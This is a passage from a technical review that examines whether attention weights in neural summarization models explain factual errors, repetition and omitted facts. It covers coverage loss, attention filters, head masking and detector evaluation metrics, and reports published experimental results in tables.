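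Marfurt and Henderson report that annotators agreed with the majority 94.6% of the time overall, 86.3% for extrinsic hallucinations and 73.9% for intrinsic ones. These figures make agreement look stronger than it is, because a two-to-one majority among three annotators already gives 67%. The figure for intrinsic hallucinations is therefore close to the minimum.

Agreement also depends on how hard the task is. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of long passages from novels, reports agreement of 0.902 between two annotators. They saw each faulty summary next to a sound one of the same text, which makes errors easier to find than in a summary shown alone.

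Separate teams also disagree. When Tang and colleagues merged their nine collections, they found 100 summaries that one team had labelled consistent and another inconsistent. Teams were especially inconsistent in labelling errors as intrinsic or extrinsic. FRANK's workers and Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged the same XSum summaries but reported very different proportions of error types, partly because their categories don't correspond exactly. If attention seems to predict intrinsic errors in one collection but not in another, differences in labelling may be the reason.

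### Why rare errors are hard to detect

A detector that finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items would find 51 of the 57 hallucinated words in the adapted FRANK data, but it would also flag 1,564 of the 15,643 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are errors, would be about 3%, so a user would have to check more than 30 flagged words to find one hallucination.

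The next table applies the same two rates to other data.

| Data | Items with errors | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted FRANK, words | 57 of 15,700 | 51 | 1,564 | 3% |
| Adapted FRANK, sentences | 31 of 897 | 28 | 87 | 24% |
| Adapted FRANK, summaries | 23 of 250 | 21 | 23 | 48% |
| TLHD-CNNDM, words | 299 of 2,100 | 269 | 180 | 60% |
| LongNovel test set, summaries | 300 of 600 | 270 | 30 | 90% |

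Half of LongNovel's test set is faulty by design. That split is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't reflect how often a summarizer fails. To reach even 50% precision on the FRANK words without missing more errors, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.3%.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on erroneous items and the accuracy on correct items, is 90% in every row of the table. It prevents a detector from scoring well by never flagging anything, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will face. AUROC has the same weakness. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall (the share of errors found), does depend on how rare errors are, and random guessing gets a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of items that are errors.

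AUROC and PR-AUC can rank two datasets in opposite orders. Marfurt and Henderson tested a baseline that flags words missing from the article. Its AUROC was higher on the FRANK words than on TLHD-CNNDM (0.879 versus 0.685), but its PR-AUC was lower (0.068 versus 0.282). The baseline separated errors from correct words better in the FRANK data, but errors there were so rare that most of the words it flagged were correct.

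Huang and Lane use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 depends on the error rate. A detector that flags every word would have an F1 of about 0.64 on the older XSum summaries (46.6% of words unsupported) and about 0.06 on the RAGTruth summaries (3% unsupported). An F1 of 0.5 could therefore be poor for the XSum summaries but impressive for the RAGTruth ones.

The rarity of hallucinated words also makes results less certain. The 57 hallucinated words in the FRANK data come from 23 summaries, and words from the same mistake tend to have similar attention, so a detector's score could change noticeably if a few of the articles were different. Researchers should therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole summaries rather than individual words.

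### What a sound test requires

The attention weights must come from the model that wrote the summary, because another model's weights reflect its own processing of the text, which may be unrelated to how the error arose. Artificial errors raise a similar problem. Language models created some of LongNovel's faulty summaries by rewriting human summaries to insert chosen kinds of mistake. A summarizer's attention to these texts can't explain the mistakes, because the summarizer didn't make them. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) also found that simple artificial errors don't resemble the ones models make on XSum.

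A detector usually produces a score, and researchers have to decide how high a score counts as an error. If they choose this threshold on the test data, the result will be too optimistic, as with the choice of layers and heads. Tang and colleagues choose thresholds on separate validation data, and their results show that the choice can change which checker scores higher. On recent systems' CNN/DailyMail summaries, the checker SummaC-Conv had a balanced accuracy of 70.3% with a separate threshold for each collection and 61.0% with a single threshold, while another checker, QuestEval, had 63.7% with separate thresholds and 70.2% with a single one.

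Attention should be compared with simpler signals too.

 

Word overlap is the obvious baseline for detecting unsupported content. On the FRANK words, a detector that Marfurt and Henderson built partly from attention barely beat this baseline on AUROC (0.893 against 0.879) but clearly beat it on PR-AUC (0.178 against 0.068).

The model's own confidence is another possible signal of error, and it can be measured without looking at attention. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that models are more likely to favour hallucinated content when they are uncertain about the next word. In an example from Cao and Wang, BART added two details about a football match that weren't in the article. BART gave a probability of 0.92 to the first name "Wayne", which was correct, and 0.10 to the start of "Manchester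 City", which was wrong.

Errors and attention can both change over the course of a summary, so a fair test compares words at similar positions. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that unsupported content tends to appear towards the end of long summaries, and considers whether models by then attend more to their own text than to the source. If both are true, low attention to the source will predict errors even if the two are related only through position.

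Differences between systems can mislead in the same way. Suppose one summarizer has diffuse attention and makes many errors, while another has focused attention and makes few. In the pooled data, diffuse attention will predict errors even if it doesn't predict them within either system. Pagnoni and colleagues found this with FEQA, a checker that generates questions from a summary and tries to answer them from the article. Its scores rose with human judgements in the pooled data, but the correlation fell to 0.00 once they controlled for system and dataset. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.78 with PolyTope scores across systems but only 0.40 across individual summaries.

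Results also need to be reported separately for each type of error. In TLHD-CNNDM, 83% of the hallucinated words are extrinsic, so a detector could miss every intrinsic error and still score well overall. Attention-based detectors may well have this weakness. Onyshchuk and colleagues argue that their measure can detect when a model fails to retrieve information from the source, but not when it misuses information it did retrieve. Its AUROC was 0.937 for outputs with no support in the source and 0.629 for outputs with some connection to it.

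Omissions need labels on the source, because the summary has no faulty word to mark. PolyTope's error logs help because they contain the missing text. For the quokka summary, the log includes the sentence about the criminal charges, so an analyst can look up how much attention the matching words in the article received. Most of the omissions are probably long enough to match to the article this way, since 191 of the 193 that annotators found in one extractive system's summaries were whole sentences. But the logs don't list the key points that a summary did include, so someone would still have to mark those for comparison.

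Automatic labels are cheaper than human annotations but less suitable. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* can count an entity as omitted even if it appears only in the reference summary. Such an entity has no position in the source, so there is no attention to measure.

### From association to cause

If a detector passes all these tests, attention is correlated with errors but may not cause them. For example, an unfamiliar name in the article might make the model uncertain, and that uncertainty might cause both diffuse attention and an error in the summary. Diffuse attention would then be a useful warning sign, but making the attention more focused wouldn't fix the summary.

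To test whether attention causes an error, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the output changes. For the false statement that Mayor Bell opposed the closure of the Harwick library, they could block only the attention to "Anna Reyes opposed it" at the step where the model writes "opposed". If the model then writes "supported", its choice of verb depended on that attention. They would also need to block a similar amount of attention elsewhere, because almost any disturbance might change the word. Finally, they would need to repeat the test on correct sentences to see whether it breaks those just as often.

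Changing the source text is easier but tests something different. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* tests explanations by altering the input and checking whether the model can still predict the same word. This can show that a summary word depended on certain source words, but not that the information travelled through the attention weights an analyst examined, since the encoder also mixes information between positions.

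Van der Poel and colleagues found that hallucination was associated with uncertainty, then tested an intervention. When the model is uncertain about the next word, their method switches from choosing the most probable word to favouring words whose probability is raised by the source. On XSum, this lowered the probability of hallucinated words without reducing ROUGE. The result shows that uncertainty can be used to find steps where a different choice of words helps. Whether uncertainty causes hallucination remains untested, because the intervention changed how the system chose its words and not how uncertain the model was.

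## Does cumulative attention explain why a summary repeats itself?

The idea that cumulative attention might explain repetition comes from machine translation. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural system that translated the Chinese word for "close" twice and skipped the word for "be forced to". Pre-neural systems kept a list of the source words they had translated, so they could not translate a word again. Neural systems had no such list, so Tu and colleagues used a running record of attention instead. See and colleagues then adapted this record to summarization.

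### The coverage mechanism

At decoding step t, the pointer-generator adds up the weights that each source token i received at earlier steps:

c(t, i) = a(1, i) + a(2, i) + … + a(t − 1, i)

These sums form the coverage vector, which starts at zero. The model uses them when it scores the source tokens for the next step:

score(t, i) = vᵀ tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + w_c c(t, i) + b)

Here h_i is the encoder's vector for token i, s_t is the decoder's current state, and the model learns the other parameters in training. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. The extra term lets the model learn to score a token lower if that token has already received a lot of attention, but the formula doesn't require this.

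The pressure comes from a coverage loss, which See and colleagues add to the ordinary training loss at each step:

coverage loss = min(a(t, 1), c(t, 1)) + min(a(t, 2), c(t, 2)) + … over all source tokens

Each term is the smaller of a token's current attention weight and its past total, so it is large only if the decoder attends to the token now and also attended to it before. Ignoring a token adds no penalty, which suits summarization.

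The table applies the loss to the first two steps of the three imaginary decoders from earlier, with source words "council", "closes" and "library".

| Decoder | Step 1 | Step 2 | Coverage loss at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the source | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Stays on the first word | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1 |
| Spreads its attention evenly | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1 |

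At step 1, the loss is 0 for all three decoders because there is no past attention. At step 2, the loss is at its maximum for both the decoder that spreads its attention evenly and the one that stays on "council". The loss therefore penalizes diffuse attention as well as repeated attention, and a model can reduce it just by focusing more sharply.

See and colleagues trained the pointer-generator without coverage for almost 230,000 iterations and then with coverage for another 3,000, which took about two hours. The coverage loss fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. Doubling the weight of the coverage loss reduced that loss further but made the model worse at predicting the reference summaries.

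### The effect on repetition and other errors

Without coverage, the summaries contained many duplicated word sequences and sentences. Adding it almost eliminated the repetition, leaving about as much as in the human-written references. ROUGE-1 rose from 36.44 to 39.53, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, rose from 15.66 to 17.28. These gains are weaker evidence because other changes can produce them. For example, Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, raised their own pointer-generator's ROUGE-1 from 36.3 to 38.0 just by favouring longer summaries.

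See and colleagues also tried feeding the coverage vector into the attention computation without adding the coverage loss, but this did not noticeably reduce repetition. The lack of a record of past attention was therefore not the only reason the original model repeated itself. One possible reason the record didn't help is that, during training, the decoder always continues the reference summary, which seldom repeats itself, so the model has little opportunity to learn to use the record to avoid repetition.

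PolyTope, the error-annotation scheme described in the previous section, shows what coverage did to other errors. Huang and colleagues counted these in summaries of the same 150 articles:

| Error | Without coverage | With coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 68 | 11 |
| Omission | 286 | 256 |
| Addition | 117 | 143 |
| Intrinsic inaccuracy | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 485 | 426 |

Duplications fell by 84%. The other three categories together went from 417 errors to 415, so almost all of the overall improvement came from fewer duplications. The change in intrinsic inaccuracies is too small to be meaningful.

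There were 57 fewer duplications, 30 fewer omissions and 26 more additions. This would make sense if a new sentence usually replaced a repeated one and was about as likely to supply a missing key point as an irrelevant detail, though the counts can't confirm it. See and colleagues' tennis example fits this explanation, because the summary with coverage no longer repeated that Dominic Thiem had given Andy Murray a scare. It said once that Murray had beaten Thiem, then added that Murray was waiting to learn his next opponent, which the reference also includes. It also added that Thiem had lost to Aljaz Bedene in an earlier tournament, which the reference omits.

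Coverage may also harm summaries that had no repetition to begin with. On articles where the plain pointer-generator produced no duplication, Huang and colleagues found that adding coverage lowered the average PolyTope score from 77.54 to 74.07. Part of this drop could come from how they selected the articles, which ruled out duplication in the plain model's summaries but not in the coverage model's. They suggest that coverage forces attention to move steadily rightwards through the article. However, the loss itself does not favour that direction, because it would be no higher for a decoder that worked backwards without returning to anything.

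Gui, Tian and colleagues (2019) object to coverage for a different reason in *Attention Optimization for Abstractive Document Summarization*. If the decoder attends to the wrong place early on, coverage discourages it from returning there when that place becomes relevant. They penalize diffuse attention and repeated attention separately. For repetition, they subtract each source token's highest single weight from its cumulative attention and penalize differences between the results. In the three-step example from earlier, the results are (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for the scanning decoder and (1.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the decoder that stays on the first word, so this loss penalizes only the second. It also doesn't penalize the even decoder, which the coverage loss does.

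Gui and colleagues' model reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.45 with only the penalty for diffuse attention, close to the 39.75 of their pointer-generator with coverage. Adding the penalty on cumulative attention raised the score to 40.29 and reduced repetition to about the level of the reference summaries. But they also used trigram blocking, which prevents the system from repeating any three-word sequence in a summary. Their sample outputs from the simpler models contain whole repeated sentences, which blocking would have prevented. If they applied it only to the final model, blocking alone could explain the fall in repetition.

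### Repetition in convolutional summarizers

In *Reducing repetition in convolutional abstractive summarization*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a summarizer built on a convolutional network, which processes text in overlapping windows of neighbouring tokens. When it wrote the same sentence twice, the attention maps of the two copies were very similar. This evidence comes from example summaries rather than a count, so it doesn't show how often attention returns to a passage without the summary repeating itself.

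They also found repetition that came from the source article. One football article stated in two places that Oriol Romeu was on loan at Stuttgart, and its summary stated it twice. A decoder can produce such a repetition by attending to each passage once. Neither passage then has an unusually high attention total, so cumulative attention would not reveal the repetition unless the analyst first grouped source sentences with the same meaning.

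Liu and colleagues developed a remedy for each cause. The first, an attention filter, divides the source and the summary into segments at punctuation marks. It works as follows:

1. After each summary segment, the filter adds up the attention that each source token received while the decoder wrote that segment.
2. It picks the source tokens with the highest totals, as many as there are tokens in the summary segment.
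3. If more than three of them are in the same source segment, it marks that segment as used.
4. From then on, it replaces the attention weights on the used segment with a minimal value.

The filter therefore uses cumulative attention, but only over one segment of the summary at a time. In an article about Justin Timberlake and Jessica Biel, the basic model wrote "the couple announced the pregnancy in january" twice. With the filter, the second copy became "it is the first baby for both".

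The other remedy, backtracking, uses only the text. If a new sentence shares more than five consecutive words with an earlier one, or a run longer than half the shorter sentence, the system restarts the summary and bars the word that began the repeated sentence.

The table compares these remedies with others on CNN/DailyMail. Repeated text is the share of words that belong to a sequence of three or more words found in more than one sentence. Four judges rated 300 summaries per method for readability on a scale of 1 to 5, taking factual errors into account.

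| Method | Repeated text | ROUGE-2 | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.86% | 14.25 | 2.95 |
| Dividing attention by past attention | 17.94% | 14.20 | 3.18 |
| Training penalty on totals above 1 | 16.46% | 14.41 | 3.75 |
| Coverage mechanism | 7.77% | 14.81 | 3.66 |
| Attention filter | 3.27% | 15.38 | 4.42 |
| Trigram blocking | 0% | 15.47 | 3.62 |
| Backtracking | 0.44% | 15.45 | 3.87 |
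| Filter and backtracking | 0.80% | 17.02 | 4.57 |
| Human-written references | 0.51% | – | 5 (by definition) |

Methods that act on attention differ widely in how much they reduce repetition. Dividing by past attention barely helped, and See and colleagues had also rejected it because it distorted the attention too much. The filter removed more than four-fifths of the repeated text.

Trigram blocking removed all of the repetition, but the summaries were less readable than the filter's. In the Timberlake example, blocking led the model to write "silas randall timberlake , who died in 2012". Silas is the newborn son, and his father's grandfather was the one who had died. Preventing the repetition without changing what the model attended to seems to have replaced one error with a worse one. This is some evidence that attention is closer to the source of the problem than the repeated words are.

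### Does repeated attention cause repeated text?

In the pointer-generator, attention directly affects repetition because the model mostly copies words in proportion to their attention weights. Lowering the attention on a sentence that the summary has already used makes the model less likely to copy it again. The result may not carry over to BART and other Transformers which lack a copy mechanism.

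Repeated text can also cause repeated attention. Once the decoder has started a sentence for the second time, it will probably attend to the same part of the source to finish it, and that attention can in turn lead to more repeated text.

A model can also repeat itself without returning to the same source words. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) notes that a decoder can still repeat phrases based on its own internal states, even when a mechanism makes it use different parts of the source. The paper's remedy is to let the decoder attend to its own earlier steps. In *Cutting-off Redundant Repeating Generations for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, Suzuki and Nagata (2017) reduced repetition by estimating the maximum number of times each word should appear in the output and using that estimate to control the decoder. In PolyTope's counts, the copying mechanism alone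 halved duplications, mainly by reducing repeated words rather than repeated sentences. BART hardly ever repeated itself in those counts, although it has no coverage mechanism.

A strict limit on cumulative attention would be a more direct test. In *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018) limited the total attention each source word could receive. In German-to-English translation, the limit alone reduced their repetition score, which counts repetitions beyond those in the reference, only from 3.37 to 3.29. The score fell to 2.67 when they also let the model give most words exactly zero attention. The small effect of the limit alone is only weak evidence against attention as the main cause, because the limit was generous. It was one more than the number of words each source word was expected to produce, so a word expected to produce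 one could receive two full units of attention, enough to translate it twice.

### Can a penalty explain a model trained without one?

The coverage experiment shows that training a model to avoid repeated attention reduces repetition, but not that repeated attention caused the repetition in the original model. Trigram blocking also stops repetition, whatever its cause. The 3,000 extra iterations could also change more than the model's attention, so the decoder may have learned to avoid repetition partly by other means.

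Gehrmann and colleagues come closer to testing an unmodified model, because they trained a pointer-generator without coverage and applied a penalty only when it wrote summaries. During beam search, a draft loses points for every unit of attention above 1 that a source token has accumulated. Totals of (1, 1, 1) incur no penalty, while (2.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an excess of 1.4. Adding this penalty to a length penalty that favours longer summaries raised ROUGE-1 from 38.0 to 38.9, and trigram blocking raised it to 39.1.

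This suggests that cumulative attention can help identify worse drafts even in a model trained without a penalty on it. But Gehrmann and colleagues measured the improvement in ROUGE scores, not whether repetition fell. The penalty would also work if repetition caused high attention totals, rather than the reverse, because rejecting drafts with high totals would still reject repetitive ones.

Two experiments could test whether high cumulative attention causes repetition or results from it. Researchers could take a model trained without a penalty and, at the step where it starts to repeat a sentence, block its attention to the source words behind the first copy, with the same controls as for the Mayor Bell error. They could also force the decoder to begin a repeated sentence and check whether its attention returns to those source words. If only the second experiment had an effect, high cumulative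 attention would be a sign of repetition and not its cause.

Training with a coverage loss can also change what the attention totals mean, because it pushes the model to use attention as a record of what it has already covered. A diagnostic that works on such a model may fail on one trained without that loss. Even then, the record is imprecise. Tu and colleagues warn that the weight on a source position doesn't measure how much of that word the system has translated, because the encoder's vector also contains information from the surrounding words. When they trained their system to make each source word's total match the number of target words it should produce, attention matched human word alignments slightly better, but the translations got worse.

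## Does low cumulative attention show what a summary left out?

An omission leaves no faulty words in the summary to inspect, so some researchers look for omissions in source passages that received little attention. Researchers at the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka have used this idea to build a tool for readers. *Understanding omitted facts in transformer-based abstractive summarization* (2024) finds the source words with the least influence on a summary, according to cross-attention, and passes them to a large language model to explain what the summary omits and why. Panawenna (2025), in *Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models*, extends the method from words to sentences.

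### From attention weights to omitted facts

Panawenna's method has four steps:

1. Score each source token by its relevance to the whole summary. If cross-attention is the measure of relevance, this score is a form of cumulative attention.
2. Average the scores within each sentence, and flag every sentence whose average is below the average for all tokens in the document.
3. Extract 30 key phrases of up to three words from the source, using a program called KeyBERT that looks for phrases similar in meaning to the document as a whole. Keep only the flagged sentences that contain a key phrase.
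4. Give a language model the source, the summary and the remaining sentences, and ask it to explain in about 100 tokens which facts are missing and why.

Take the summary of the Harwick article that omitted the closure of the library: "Harwick's council held a vote on Tuesday, and Anna Reyes opposed the plan." If each of its 13 words is one token, the source receives 13 units of attention. Suppose the four source sentences share them like this:

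| Source sentence | Words | Total attention | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Bell supported the plan and Reyes opposed it | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |
| The closure will save £200,000 a year | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| A clinic will move into the building | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

The average for the whole article is 13/44, or 0.30, so the method flags the last two sentences. The first sentence contains the main omission, but the method doesn't flag it because the decoder used it to write "council", "vote" and "Tuesday". Scoring single words, as the 2024 paper does, might catch "close" and "library", but it would also pick up many unimportant words.

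The threshold also flags sentences even when the summary is excellent, because at least one sentence always scores below the document's average unless all of them score the same. An attention sink makes this worse by raising the average, which can push ordinary sentences below it. The algorithm accepts scores from any method and has no rule for removing sinks.

### Results on research papers and news

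Panawenna tested the method on 50 documents from each of three datasets: medical papers from PubMed, scientific papers from arXiv, and news articles from XSum. All the papers had fewer than 2,000 words because longer ones needed too much computing power. Two Transformers built for long documents, BigBirdPegasus and LongT5, generated the summaries, and ChatGPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku generated the explanations. As a baseline, the same language model generated an explanation from only the source and the summary.

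The table shows ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an explanation shares with the source sentences whose key phrases are missing from the summary.

| Dataset | Summarizer | Explanations by | Baseline | With all low-attention sentences | With those containing key phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | BigBirdPegasus | ChatGPT-4o | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.195 |
| PubMed | LongT5 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.173 | 0.151 | 0.173 |
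| arXiv | BigBirdPegasus | ChatGPT-4o | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.194 |
| arXiv | LongT5 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.204 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| arXiv | BigBirdPegasus | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.349 | 0.301 | 0.269 |
| arXiv | LongT5 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.280 |
| XSum | LongT5 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.251 |

The full method beat the baseline on PubMed with BigBirdPegasus and narrowly on XSum. It tied on PubMed with LongT5 and lost in all four arXiv experiments. Using low-attention sentences without the key-phrase filter gave worse explanations than the baseline on this measure in every experiment.

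Even the gain of 0.010 on PubMed may be noise. Panawenna also ran the experiments with a gradient-based relevance score in place of attention. The baseline uses neither score, yet its XSum result differed by 0.016 between the two sets of runs (0.229 in one and 0.245 in the other).

The method did better on BERTScore, improving the score in six of the seven experiments, but by no more than 0.007. Panawenna suggests that Claude 3 Haiku tends to copy the article's exact words when it gets no extra information, which would raise its ROUGE score.

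Medical professionals also rated both kinds of explanation for five PubMed articles on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Question | Baseline | Panawenna's method |
|---|---|---|
| Factually consistent | 3.11 | 3.26 |
| Complete | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Relevant | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Coherent | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Useful for deciding whether to read the article | 3.26 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.16 | 3.17 |

The averages are consistent with 35 ratings per question, which would mean seven people each rated five articles. If so, the two methods' total scores differ by two points over 175 ratings, which is effectively a tie. The baseline scored slightly higher on completeness, the question closest to omission.

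### What the tests measure

The ROUGE test is partly circular because KeyBERT's phrases help determine which sentences go into both the prompt and the reference text. A language model that repeats the sentences in its prompt will therefore tend to score well, even if attention is unrelated to the omissions. A fairer comparison would give the language model an equal number of key-phrase sentences chosen without regard to attention. If it scored as well with those, using attention to choose the sentences would not be improving the score.

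The reference text is also a poor record of what a summary omits. KeyBERT extracts 30 key phrases from the source but only 10 from the summary, so at least 20 source phrases count as missing even if the summary is complete. A fact that the summary states in different words can also count as missing. PolyTope's annotators marked real omissions by hand, but nobody did so here, so the experiments can't show how many omissions the method finds or how many of its flags are wrong.

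In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in summaries of hospital stays without using attention. They trained a model on 3,500 past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. For a new summary, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and asks a language model which of them the summary does not cover.

Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. The difference between these figures shows how much even experts disagree about what a summary should contain. The review included no deliberately wrong candidates to test how readily the clinicians would confirm one, and it didn't measure how many omissions the system missed.

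Lin and colleagues treat importance and coverage as separate questions. Low attention doesn't directly measure either. A sentence about a patient's normal blood pressure may get little attention because it doesn't matter, and a reader can check whether the summary mentions it without looking at attention. Attention could, however, help explain why the model left something out.

Panawenna says in the thesis that its explanations reflect the summarizer's reasoning, but the experiments don't test this. The language model that writes the reasons is given the source, the summary and a list of sentences, but not the summarizer's attention weights or any other part of its internal computation. If it writes that the Harwick summary left out the savings because the summary focused on the politics, that is a guess from the text. The guess may be plausible, and the clinicians' ratings roughly measure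 plausibility. To test whether it is faithful, researchers would have to change something in the summarizer and see whether the omission goes away.

### Blocking attention to part of the source

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, did change the summarizer's attention. While BART wrote a summary, they blocked chosen source tokens in some of its cross-attention heads by setting the tokens' scores to negative infinity before the softmax. A blocked token gets a weight of 0, and the other weights grow to keep the total at 1. In the three-word example from the first section, blocking "council" lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0 and raises "closes" from 0.24 to 0.73 and "library" from 0.09 to 0.27.

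They first used ideal masks, which blocked every source word that didn't match the reference summary. They compared the resulting ROUGE scores with the scores they got by spreading the same head's attention evenly over the source. On samples of 1,000 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the New York Times, the masks generally helped most in the top layers. The largest gain on CNN/DailyMail came from masking 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer.

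The effect of masking all the heads in a layer differed from the sum of the effects of masking each head separately. This is a problem for cumulative attention, which usually averages over heads as if each contributed independently.

Ideal masks require a reference summary, so Cao and Wang then trained a separate model to predict which source words belong in the summary. They chose which heads to mask by trying different sets on the samples.

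| Dataset | Heads masked | ROUGE-1 without masking | ROUGE-1 with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | all 16 in layer 1 | 44.19 | 45.54 |
| New York Times | 12 in layer 3 | 53.00 | 53.52 |
| XSum | 12 in layer 3 | 45.36 | 45.35 |

Predicted masks worked best near the bottom of the decoder (layer 1 is the lowest), whereas ideal masks worked best at the top. This may be because the predictions contain mistakes. If a mask wrongly hides an important word in a low layer, the layers above can still attend to it.

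Cao and Wang suggest that masking works better when summaries reuse more of the article's wording. This fits the lack of a gain on XSum, where summaries reuse less of it than on CNN/DailyMail. The right words in the source are easier to identify when the summary will contain them.

The effect was larger when BART had been trained on a different kind of article. A version trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 31.11 on New York Times articles without masking and 35.13 with masks from a predictor trained on New York Times data. BART's parameters stayed the same, so the improvement came from changing what it could attend to.

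Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries. They found the masked summary more informative in 36.0% of judgements and the unmasked one in 19.3%. The rest were ties. Masking made little difference to whether the summary agreed with the source.

This is good evidence that cross-attention affects which content BART selects. It is weaker evidence about omissions, because the masks hid words that the predictor classified as unimportant. The masks may have helped by removing distractions, and the experiment doesn't show that the key facts BART originally left out had received little attention. The masks also set weights to exactly zero, which is more drastic than the low weights an analyst finds in a normal summary.

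### Adding attention to neglected content

A more direct test is to raise the attention on something that a summary would normally leave out and see whether it appears. Xiao, Miculicich and colleagues (2022), in *Attend to the Right Context*, came close to this when they adapted general summarizers to write about a requested topic or person. They calculated how similar each source word is to the words of the request, turned the results into a second set of attention weights, and mixed them with the model's own:

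new weights = w × relevance to the request + (1 − w) × original cross-attention

They tried values of w from 0.01 to 0.30 without further training. If a word's original weight is 0.02, its relevance weight is 0.20 and w is 0.10, its new weight is 0.038, almost double the original.

They used two datasets in which people had written different summaries of the same article for different requests. In one of them, the requested person or organization may not be central to the article, so a general summary might well omit it. The change brought the output of BART, PEGASUS and a third summarizer closer to the requested summaries, and it helped more when the task needed more control.

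Too much added attention made the models repeat words, which fits the link between attention and repetition described in the previous section. Researchers therefore can't keep raising the weight on a missing fact until it appears, because the summary may become repetitive first.

The results suggest that low attention can contribute to an omission. But Xiao and colleagues measured how well whole summaries matched a reference, not whether particular missing facts appeared. To test whether low attention explains the missing closure in the Harwick summary, someone would have to increase the attention on "close" and "library" and check whether the closure then appears, and whether the same increase on other words leaves it out.

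### Changing the fact instead of the attention

Researchers can also test the connection between a fact and a summary without looking at attention. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. One source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. Changing this to "two thirds" should greatly lower the probability of a summary that gives the original figure, but hardly affect one that only says "a large share".

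A test of this signal used 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary included a fact and the other left it out. With up to three replacements per fact, AUROC was 0.764 to 0.825 across four language models. In a simpler version of the test, deleting the fact gave an AUROC of 0.731 to 0.787, while deleting unrelated text gave 0.493 to 0.527, about the same as guessing. This signal concerns one specific fact, unlike a low attention total for a sentence.

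The signal also depends heavily on wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. They also created the omissions by editing human summaries with fixed rules, so the language models that scored the summaries had not written them. The results can therefore help show whether a fact is missing, but not why a summarizer left it out.

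### Is low attention necessary or sufficient?

A summary can omit a fact even when the sentence containing it received a lot of attention. As the Harwick example shows, the decoder can attend to a sentence for one fact and leave out another. It can also attend to important words without writing them. Cao and Wang found that BART's lower layers attend to words that appear in the reference summary but that the decoder isn't writing at that step, while the top layers focus more on words it is about to copy. A high total that comes mostly from the lower layers is therefore a poor sign that the summary will mention the word.

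A source sentence can receive little total attention even when the summary reports its fact, because reporting the fact may take only a few decoding steps. A typical CNN/DailyMail article has 29 sentences and a 67-token summary, so an even share is about 2.3 units of attention per sentence. Suppose the decoder gives one sentence 60% of its attention for the three steps in which it writes a fact from that sentence, and 0.5% at each of the other 64 steps. The sentence's total is about 2.1. If all the sentences are equally long, Panawenna's method would flag this one as neglected, even though the summary reports its fact.

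Plots by Manakul and Gales also show that most source sentences receive some attention even when they contain nothing important, possibly because every sentence has a full stop that attracts weight. This background attention makes it harder to tell a neglected fact from an unimportant one. BART needs only its five most attended sentences at each step, but these can change from step to step, so the same five might not be enough for the whole summary.

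Manakul and Gales also retrained BART to concentrate nearly all its attention on a few sentences. Using only the five sentences with the most attention at each step, the retrained model scored 44.22 on ROUGE-1, about the same as ordinary BART with the whole article (44.03). With five random sentences, it scored 28.43, while ordinary BART scored 39.06. The retrained model apparently relied more on the sentences it attended to, so low attention might be a better guide to its omissions. But because it is a different model, its attention couldn't explain what ordinary BART had left out.

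Low cumulative attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an omission. It comes close to being sufficient only in the extreme case where every head in every layer gives zero weight to all the positions that carry a fact. An encoder-decoder model could not then get that fact from the source, but it could still include the fact in the summary if it had learned it in training or guessed it from the rest of the article.

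## Does attention reveal content that the source does not support?

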